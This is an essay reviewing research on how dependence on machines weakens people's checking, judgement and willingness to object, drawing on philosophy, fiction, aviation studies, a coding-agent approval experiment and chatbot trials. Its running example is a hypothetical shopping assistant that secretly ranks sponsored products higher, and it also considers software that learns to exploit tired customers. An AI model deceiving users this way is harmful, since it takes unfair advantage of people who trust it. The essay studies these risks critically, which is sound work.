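# How dependence on machines can stop people noticing, or minding, exploitation by machines

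## What the worry is: dependence, exploitation, and two ways of failing to respond

People depend on a machine when it has become hard to give up because they have lost the skills, alternatives or habits they would need without it. Since at least 1863, writers have feared that such dependence will stop people noticing when someone uses the machine to take unfair advantage of them, or stop them minding when they do notice.

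An AI shopping assistant, for example, searches the shops for a customer and recommends a product. Some manufacturers pay the assistant's owner a commission, and in return it moves their products up the list without telling the customer why. When she asks for a washing machine, she gets a decent one that costs $40 more than an equally good model from a manufacturer that pays no commission. In her first month, she compared the assistant's suggestions with those of a review site. Two years later, she has stopped comparing and no longer remembers which features matter, and the review site has closed. The assistant also stores her addresses, her card details and a record of everything she owns. She now depends on it, because although she could still leave, doing so would take several evenings of work and her first few purchases would probably be worse.

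Dependence starts with heavy use, but heavy use alone is not dependence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10%. These figures include both people who could easily stop and people who could not. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, list overreliance among the emerging risks of AI. The 272 experts they surveyed in late 2025 judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks overall, and gave developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most of the responsibility for addressing those risks. These are expert opinions about 24 risks taken together,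 so they are weak evidence of how much harm dependence does by itself.

### What makes it exploitation

To exploit someone, in the sense that concerns most moral philosophers, is to take unfair advantage of them. A chess player who exploits a hole in an opponent's defence does nothing wrong, because the advantage is fair (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Exploitation*, 2001). Most philosophers also hold that the exploiter must gain something at the victim's expense, which separates exploitation from plain abuse or discrimination, where the wrongdoer may gain nothing.

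The victim may agree to the deal and even gain from it. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave the example of a passer-by who sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert. The hiker consents, and she is far better off than she would have been without the water, but worse off than she would have been under a fair sale. The same is true of the shopper. She has gained a good washing machine and a free evening compared with having no assistant, but has lost $40 compared with using one that ranked products honestly. Neither her consent to the terms of service nor her satisfaction with the washing machine shows that the owner treated her fairly.

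Philosophers disagree about what makes exploitation unfair. One possible answer is that the exploiter takes too large a share of the gains from the exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this idea on the hiker. If she values her life at $1 million and pays $1,000 to save it, she gets about 99.9% of the gain, which would imply that she was exploiting the man with the water. Wertheimer proposed instead that a fair price is what the goods would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side could use the other's ignorance or desperation.

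His test needs qualifying, because it is often legitimate to charge for knowing more than the customer, as universities do. A shopper uses an assistant because it has more information than she does, and its owner may fairly earn money from that. But concealing that places on the list are for sale is deception, which is much harder to defend. Dependence adds pressure, because the harder it is for her to leave, the higher the mark-up she will tolerate.

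The customer brought the dependence on herself, since nobody made her stop reading reviews, and this might seem to count against her. Some philosophers take this seriously, because people have less reason to stay out of difficulty if traders must always spare those who get themselves into it. Others reply with the case of a hiker who is stranded through her own bad planning and whose rescuer demands everything she owns. Matt Zwolinski holds that the rescuer still exploits her. A middle position allows people to profit from a weakness that others have brought on themselves, but only within limits. This seems to suit the shopping case best. The owner may charge for a convenience that the customer has grown used to, but may not secretly sell her trust to a manufacturer.

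When a machine does the work, it can be hard to say who the exploiter is. Benjamin Ferguson argues that someone is an exploiter only if he gains unfairly and believes, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs the other party. An owner who sells places on the list meets both conditions. Suppose instead that the owner only instructs the software to maximise sales, and the software learns by trial and error that tired customers late at night accept expensive suggestions. Nobody planned this, but the owner may still be at fault for not looking, and Ferguson's "ought to have believed" covers that kind of negligence. It is much less clear whether software could itself gain or hold the required belief. The term "machine-driven exploitation" leaves that question open, since it means taking unfair advantage of people through an automated system, whether the system serves its owner's aim or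 pursues one of its own.

### Faults and exploitation

Machines also harm people by accident. If a programming error adds $3 to some of the shopper's orders, she loses money, but nobody has exploited her. If the owner later discovers the error and quietly keeps the money, the exploitation begins then, even though the code hasn't changed.

Deliberate overcharging can be harder to catch than a random fault because the owner can hide it. A random fault occurs whether or not anyone is checking. If it spoils 2% of orders, a consumer group that checks 100 orders picked at random has only about a 13% chance of missing it. An owner who overcharges on 2% of orders can target only customers who never compare prices, and can keep each overcharge too small to prompt a complaint. If the owner can also recognise the consumer group's test accounts, the group could check thousands of orders and find nothing.

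This matters for the evidence because most laboratory work on automation complacency (checking an automated system less often than its risks warrant) concerns faults. Typically the experimenters plant a failure in a machine that otherwise works well and count how many people catch it. Neither the machine nor its owner gains from the participant's inattention, so applying the results to exploitation is an inference that could be wrong in either direction. People might do worse against an exploiter, who can choose when and whom to cheat, or better, since many people grow wary once they know that an adviser has something to sell. Only experiments in which the machine or its owner gains from the participant's mistake can settle this, and they are scarcer.

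### Noticing and minding

The shopper can fail to respond in two ways. She may never find out that manufacturers pay for their places on the list, or she may know and carry on as before. Researchers need different measurements for each. To study noticing, they can measure how many people spot a skewed recommendation. To study minding, they have to look at people who already know, and record how angry they are, whether they complain and whether they switch. The remedies also differ, since a "sponsored" label may help a shopper who didn't know about the payments but gives no new information to one who did.

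Not minding is also harder to interpret. A customer who knows about the commission and thinks $40 a reasonable price for a free evening has made a bargain, perhaps a sensible one, and calling her complacent would be condescending. Another may feel that she ought to be annoyed but feel very little, because no person seems to have cheated her. A third dislikes the arrangement but puts up with it because she believes resistance is pointless, an attitude researchers call resignation. All three keep using the assistant, so we can't tell from usage figures alone whether people have stopped caring.

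The worry is a chain of six steps. People check a machine less when it usually works. They begin to adopt its answers as their own, including the wrong ones, a habit close to what psychologists call automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of looking for evidence oneself. They lose the skill to judge those answers through lack of practice, while the alternatives to the machine disappear or become hard to return to. They then cannot tell when someone has skewed the answers against them. If they do find out, they feel less anger than they would towards a person who cheated them. Eventually they stop objecting.

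Each step needs its own evidence, because none guarantees the next. An expert who has lost no skill can miss a well-hidden bias in a ranking, and people can resign themselves to a system they understand thoroughly. The sequence can also reverse, as when anger over a public scandal leads people to start checking again.

### The worry from 1863 to 1986

Several well-known texts describe parts of this chain. None reports an experiment, so they are most useful for identifying what is worth testing.

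Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler argued that people were breeding machines much as nature breeds animals, and were giving them ever more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors, and he thought people would probably live better as domestic animals than in their present wild state. He then called for every machine to be destroyed. If readers objected that this was impossible, he wrote, their objection proved that people were already "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

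Butler is at least half joking in the letter, where he looks forward to the courtship of steam engines, but his last step is mistaken. The fact that people cannot do without machines shows that they depend on them, not that they acquiesce, since a person can be unable to leave and furious about it. To support his conclusion, Butler would need evidence of both what people would lose by giving machines up and how those who cannot give them up feel. His well-kept domestic animals also illustrate the problem Wertheimer later raised, because they may be better off than in the wild and still get less than a fair share of what they help to produce.

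E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) is a short story about people who live underground, each alone in a room, and receive food, air, music and company from a single worldwide Machine. Its details closely match the chain. The authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface, and almost everyone quietly accepts this, so the way out disappears before anyone needs it. The engineers who understood the whole Machine have died, and their successors each know only a part. When the Machine begins to fail, the music develops gasping noises, the bath water stinks and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. People notice and complain bitterly to a committee, which promises to forward their complaints. After a while they get used to each defect, and because they no longer mind it, they stop noticing it.

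When the beds fail to appear in Forster's story, the public finally becomes enraged. People assume that someone is meddling with the Machine to make himself king, and they call for his death. The committee then admits that the apparatus that carries out repairs itself needs repair, and the rage subsides into sympathy. With no culprit to hate, people agree to wait. Researchers could look for the same pattern by checking whether people stop complaining while a defect persists, and whether their anger drops when they learn that no human being was behind it. But the story is about decay, and nobody in it profits from the Machine's defects, so it doesn't show whether people would be equally patient with a machine that was cheating them.

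By the 1970s the machines in question were computers. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had written Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's conversation, and he was startled that many users credited it with empathy. His paper *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) discussed blame under the heading "How does one insult a machine?" According to *The Limits of Computation*, a scholarly account of his thought, he foresaw that people would find it hard to contest a computer's decision because no human being would any longer answer for it. On the website Edge, the writer Nicholas Carr highlighted an argument from Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, that once an institution has built a computer deeply enough into its workings, the computer becomes an "indispensable component" that nobody can remove.

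One can check the claim about removal fairly directly by looking at what happens when organisations try to replace such systems, and what it costs them. The claim about blame is less straightforward, and Weizenbaum's own experience with Eliza complicates it. If users readily see empathy in a program, they may also see malice in one, which would make a machine quite easy to resent.

The phrase "technological somnambulism" comes from *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) by Langdon Winner, an American political theorist. According to a review of the book in boundary 2 online, his central charge is that many people "willingly sleepwalk" while technology rearranges the world around them. Winner traced this partly to the habit of thinking of technologies as tools that people can pick up and put down at will, and partly to the distance between those who make a technology and those who use it. He did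 not think the outcome was inevitable. According to *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, a college course outline of the relevant chapter, he considered technological determinism too sweeping and too passive because it ignores the real choices that come up along the way.

His sleepwalking metaphor implies that people can wake. If inattention is the problem, people who learn how a system treats them should start to behave differently, at least where they still have an alternative. If they carry on exactly as before, inattention was not the problem, and the explanation must be weak anger, resignation or a bargain they are content with.

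## Why people stop checking a machine that usually works

The shopper who stopped comparing her assistant's suggestions with a review site probably never decided to trust the assistant completely. Each time, the suggestion looked reasonable and she had other things to do, so checking was the easiest task to drop. Psychologists who study pilots, air traffic controllers and drivers explain automation complacency in much the same way. People have limited attention, and when a machine seems to be handling one task, they focus on the tasks they still have to do themselves.

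Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on this subject in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. If competition for attention is the cause, people with nothing else to do should watch a machine well, which they would not do if the cause were laziness or blind faith.

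### Watching an imperfect engine monitor

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested this with a simplified flight simulator. Participants used a joystick to keep a marker on target and moved fuel between tanks to keep the levels steady. They did both tasks manually while also watching a set of engine gauges. An automated monitor was supposed to detect and correct abnormal gauge readings, but it sometimes failed, and participants then had to spot and correct the readings themselves. The monitor was equally reliable throughout for some participants and alternated between high and low reliability for others.

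Participants whose monitor had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose monitor varied in reliability detected 82%. The difference took about 20 minutes to appear. In a second experiment, participants who only watched the monitor, with no steering or fuel to manage, caught nearly every failure whether or not its reliability varied.

The second experiment shows that the failures were visible and that people could stay alert enough to see them. It also rules out boredom, since watching gauges with nothing else to do is presumably duller than watching them while flying. People missed failures when they had something else to attend to and no new reason to look back at the monitor, such as a noticeable ten-minute drop in its performance.

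However, the comparison is between a steady machine and an unsteady one, so it doesn't by itself show that people check a machine less the better it works. The monitor also failed many times in a session, which would be unacceptable in a commercial product. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) addressed this second problem by having the monitor fail only once in half an hour. Many participants who had other tasks missed the failure, and more missed it when it came late in the session than when it came early.

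De Waard and colleagues (1999) found something similar in a driving simulator. The car steered itself and kept its distance from the traffic ahead until another vehicle suddenly cut in and the automated system did not react. Only about half the drivers took back control. These results are less precise than those of the 1993 experiment, because each driver faced a single failure and either caught it or didn't. But the drivers' situation is closer to the shopper's. She may receive dozens of good recommendations before one that costs her money, without a series of small failures to warn her.

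An earlier experiment did not find complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) asked people to watch a simulated air traffic control display for two hours and look for aircraft on conflicting courses. Some participants had a computer aid that pointed out conflicts, and the aid failed twice, once early and once late. People with the aid responded more slowly to the first failure, but the experimenters found no reliable evidence that the aid made people miss conflicts. The result can be explained by the lack of a second task to distract participants from the display. They did about as well as the 1993 participants who only watched the engine monitor. Explanations made after a result are usually suspect, but Parasuraman and his colleagues tested this one directly by removing the other tasks.

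Reports from real flights also point to competing tasks as a cause. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the American scheme through which aviation staff report their own mistakes and near misses. The most common error was a failure to monitor, and the most common reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a less common reason, but self-reports may understate it because it is easier to admit to being busy than to having trusted a machine too much.

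People do not always hand work to a machine when they can, but they are more willing to when they are busy, and seeing the machine fail does not reliably make them take the work back. In experiments by Riley that Gawron summarises, students had to correct the drift of a marker while also classifying characters as letters or numbers, and they could leave the classifying to an automated system. Only 35% used the system under normal conditions, compared with 50% when they were busiest. The share of students using it did not fall after it had failed, and in a follow-up experiment with pilots, a third left it on throughout a period of failure.

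### The objection that complacency is a "folk model"

The Aviation Safety Reporting System defines complacency as "self-satisfaction, which may result in non-vigilance". That sounds like a character flaw, and some safety researchers think the concept is little more than a way to blame people. In *Human Factors and Folk Models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) classed complacency, along with other popular terms, as a folk model. They argued that such terms replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem down into things researchers can measure. They added that explanations of this kind can't be proved wrong and get applied to accidents that have little in common. For example, if an investigator infers that a pilot was complacent only because he missed a warning, complacency can't then explain why he missed it.

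Gawron's review cites an aviation writer who used the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992 to illustrate what follows when pilots rely too much on automation. But French investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and had left the autopilot in a mode in which the same setting meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The display made the two easy to confuse. An engineer can correct a confusing display, but is less likely to look for one if the inquiry stops after blaming the crew for complacency.

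Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended several of the disputed concepts, including trust in automation, arguing that researchers had tied them to measurements. The 1993 experiment supports that defence, because the experimenters counted missed failures and showed that the misses largely disappeared when people had only one task. If people had kept missing failures when they had nothing else to do, that would have been evidence against the attention theory. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gathered evidence about attention that does not depend on hindsight, by recording where air traffic controllers looked while they used an aid that detected conflicts. Controllers who missed a conflict that the aid had failed to flag had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it.

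Attempts to measure complacency as a personal trait have been less convincing. Prinzel and colleagues, whose study Gawron also covers, gave 40 students a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation and split them into high and low scorers. The high scorers were worse both at spotting the failures of an automated system and at a tracking task they did by hand. If they had neglected the machine to concentrate on tracking, their tracking should not have suffered. Questionnaire scores also correlated with scores for everyday lapses such as overlooking signposts (0.71) and with proneness to boredom (0.60), so the questionnaire may largely identify people who are inattentive in general.

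A narrower criticism, from Moray and Inagaki's *Attention and Complacency* (2000), is harder to answer. A missed failure does not prove that someone checked too little, because anyone with several things to watch must sometimes be looking at the wrong one, even if she divides her attention as well as possible. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often. Most experiments only count misses, so they show that people with other things to do overlook a machine's failures, but not that those people were careless. It is therefore safest to use "complacency" to mean only too little checking, whatever the reason.

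### Approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Because some commands can delete files or expose passwords, these agents often pause for the programmer's approval before they act. The programmer becomes a reviewer who is supposed to check what the agent does. This seems easier to keep up than watching a dial for a fault that may never come, because the agent stops and shows the reviewer each action.

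Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people do this job. Anthropic develops the Claude AI models and sells a coding agent called Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous.

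Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. About 17% stopped it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The decline is consistent with people paying less attention as harmless requests pile up. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment at random. The early figure may matter more, because about five in six testers who saw the command early let it through, before a long session could have worn them down.

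In ordinary use, according to Anthropic, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. But when the agent presents a plan and asks whether to go ahead, people reject it 39% of the time, so the same users who approve almost every command are evidently willing to say no.

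The gap has several plausible explanations. A programmer can judge a plan against what she wants to achieve, but a command is a technical step she may not have thought about. Commands also arrive by the dozen, often while she is busy with something else. However, people may reject a plan simply because they would prefer a different one, and they seldom have such preferences about commands, so the gap doesn't measure how carefully they look for danger in each case.

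Many users go further and switch the requests off. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. These users chose to stop reviewing, perhaps hastily, rather than gradually becoming inattentive.

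The company had an interest in finding that humans performed poorly, because it published the experiment to justify replacing human approval with an automated check in a product it sells. The testers also worked in a disposable environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so some may have approved destructive commands because they judged that the damage didn't matter. Programmers guarding their own work could well do better than 13.6%. Even so, a record of human approval is poor evidence that anyone examined the action.

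### Acting on advice, and on silence

Besides missing failures because they are looking elsewhere, people can misjudge what a machine tells them. Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's advice or silence, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The shopper makes one if her assistant does not mention a seller's record of refusing refunds and she therefore buys from that seller. In a commission error, someone acts on wrong advice. She makes one if she buys the washing machine the assistant recommended even though the specifications on the page show that it will not fit her kitchen.

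Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on her research for NASA, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight short trials. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and said which button to press.

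The eight trials included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent on six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students had good reason to believe the gauges and map when the aid contradicted them.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events on which it stayed silent. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it on an average of 3.92 of six occasions (65%). Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, while 23% of students followed all six.

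On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave. Those who thought it erred more often tended to make fewer mistakes. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Skitka collected these opinions after the task, so some students may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. Still, the pattern suggests that people can doubt a machine and rely on it anyway, because they feel that the job it is doing is no longer theirs.

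One of Skitka's results fits poorly with the theory that attention moves to other tasks. If the aid had freed the students to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it didn't improve significantly. Students with the aid also found the work no easier than those without it did. They had evidently stopped watching the gauges so closely, but it isn't clear what they did with the attention they saved. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest gain in tracking, or people may ease off when something else seems to be doing the monitoring.

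Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention plays a part in both kinds of error, even though a wrong instruction draws a person's attention to the gauge that contradicts it. In some of the experiments they reviewed, people followed bad advice because they never checked the other evidence. In others, people still followed the machine's advice after looking at information that contradicted it, apparently without taking in what they saw.

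Professional pilots make commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down in response to the message. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the rule but did not apply it, which is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks people how carefully they check machines.

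Skitka suggested several causes to Aviation Today. People take mental shortcuts, make less effort when they share a task, and defer to authorities, and a computer can seem like both a colleague and an authority. The magazine also suggested that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt his own grasp of the situation more than he doubts the computer. After two years without reading a review, the shopper may likewise follow the assistant mainly because she no longer trusts her own opinion of washing machines.

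Adding a second person does not seem to solve the problem. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring, and found no significant difference in either kind of error. On-screen reminders to verify each instruction also made no difference, but training that described the errors reduced how often people followed wrong instructions.

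### Adopting an AI's answers

The students in the flight simulator could see the gauges next to the aid's instructions, but a person who asks a chatbot a question usually has nothing similar to check the answer against. She gets a complete answer in fluent prose, with reasons, and to check it she must work the problem out herself or look for another source. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of automation bias in work with AI and noted that research on such settings was still limited compared with research on older decision aids.

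Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, proposed the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a problem but keeps thinking about the whole, as when an accountant uses a calculator. In their view, it is also broader than automation bias, because the person stops deliberating altogether.

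They tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents. Each puzzle in the test has a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes a moment's work.

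In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven such puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot built into the survey, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and with equal confidence. Participants could ignore it, argue with it or never open it.

Participants opened the chatbot on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With the chatbot available, people got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Access to a wrong answer therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, which Shaw and Nave report as 15 in their abstract.

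The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the 80% figure. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The puzzles are designed to prompt a particular mistake, and the chatbot's wrong answer was that same mistake. Someone who thought of "10 cents", asked the chatbot and got the same answer counts as having followed it, although she would have answered "10 cents" without it. Comparing accuracy avoids this problem because Shaw and Nave randomly assigned people to the two groups. The comparison also includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so accuracy probably fell by more than 14 points among those who did consult it.

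The experiments don't show directly that people stopped thinking, because Shaw and Nave inferred this from participants' answers. They counted it as surrender when someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer. Across the three experiments, this happened in 73.2% of the cases where a participant consulted a wrong chatbot. In 19.7% the participant rejected the wrong answer and found the right one, and in the rest the participant rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. In some of the cases counted as surrender, the participant may have thought hard and reached the wrong conclusion with the chatbot's encouragement. People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did well on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to.

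Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence in their answers at an average of 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. More confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be correct. But people often check an answer because they doubt it, and the chatbot's errors did not make them more doubtful.

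Haste is a poor explanation for why people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and others had no time limit. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% of the time without it. The limit did lower accuracy in general, including on a puzzle that participants worked on without the chatbot.

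Money and feedback together had more effect. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, this group rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in a group without payment or feedback. Accuracy on the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. We can't tell which of the two mattered, because the same group received both.

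The improvement is less reassuring when compared with how people did alone. Each participant also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and the rewarded group got 64.2% right and the other group 42.4%. When the chatbot was wrong, the rewarded group therefore scored about 19 points below its unaided level and the other group about 12 points below. These differences are rough because they rest on one unaided puzzle per person, but they suggest that the rewards made people better at the puzzles generally and did not free them from the chatbot's influence. Outside the laboratory, people often get no feedback, as with the shopper, who is never told that her last purchase was $40 too expensive.

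The chatbot was wrong half the time, much more often than such systems are on easy puzzles in ordinary use. Participants in the first two experiments got no feedback that would reveal this, and presumably brought the trust they had formed in ordinary use. The results therefore don't show how often people are misled in daily life. A better chatbot would give fewer wrong answers, but if the single-failure experiments are a guide, people might also be less prepared for the ones that remained. Shaw and Nave tested people in one sitting on one type of puzzle, and they warn against assuming that the pattern holds for everyday decisions or for people who learn about a system over months.

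They also argue that cognitive surrender need not be irrational, since deferring to a system that is usually better than oneself can be the best policy. Their own results illustrate this. The chatbot was wrong half the time, but people with access to it still averaged about 51% correct across the puzzles it got right and those it got wrong, compared with 46% for people working alone, because its correct answers helped them more than its wrong ones hurt them.

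The same was true in the flight simulator. Skitka and colleagues report in their abstract that students without an aid outperformed those with one, and they clearly did on the events the aid missed. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for those without it. A student who looked only at her total score would have had good reason to keep using the aid, and could not have learned from that score which of its instructions had been wrong.

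## How reliance removes the skill to judge a machine and the means to leave it

The students in Skitka's flight simulator missed faults because they had stopped looking at the gauges, though they all knew how to read them. Someone who relies on a machine for years may lose the ability to understand the evidence, and then reminding her to pay attention will not help. The other ways of doing the job may also disappear, leaving even a person who spots a problem with no alternative to the machine.

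### Bainbridge's argument about practice

The classic account of how automation erodes skill is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial plant operators. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

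She first argues that physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only watching a process may handle the controls like a novice. An experienced operator changes the output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth around the target. The out-of-practice expert also can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsiness.

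Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have that time.

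The machine handles routine work and leaves people the unusual cases, including emergencies, which call for more skill than average. But the better the machine works, the less practice its operators get. Bainbridge called it the "final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The problem can stay hidden for a generation, because a plant's first operators learned the job by hand, while their successors have only watched the machine and never learned to do the work themselves.

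She also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, no person can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it may also be too poor to approve them. For someone facing an exploiter, being able to judge the machine's decisions matters more than being able to take over. The shopper needs to know enough about washing machines to recognise a bad recommendation, but she doesn't need to be able to run her own price-comparison service.

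Bainbridge drew on engineering experience and other people's studies, and did not measure skill loss herself. She mentioned a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Skilled people sometimes refuse to hand over their work, and may keep their skills as a result.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

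Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

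If AI caused the whole drop, doctors working without it were missing about a fifth of the cases they would once have caught. The study can't establish that, because the drop is between unaided examinations before and after AI was introduced, and anything else that changed that winter could also explain it. Comparing aided and unaided examinations after the introduction is reasonably fair, because the date decided whether the AI was on.

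Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload might explain the fall. The patients also differed somewhat, but Budzyń and colleagues still found the fall after adjusting for age and sex.

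The examinations with AI switched on also complicate the result. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the AI arrived, though that difference could be chance. AI generally raises detection in trials, so either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or something about the patients or the working conditions had lowered detection for everyone. The biggest falls also came at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

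A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The less experienced group's apparent gain between the first and last phases almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. The doctors with the lowest rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's figure. Individually, six of the 13 doctors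 ended up worse, five better and two about the same.

The Norwegian figures are precise enough to be evidence against a large lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were plausibly anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher after working with AI than before. The Polish estimate was 31% lower. But the two studies used different measures, and the Norwegian results would not show whether a doctor had become worse at spotting very small growths. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

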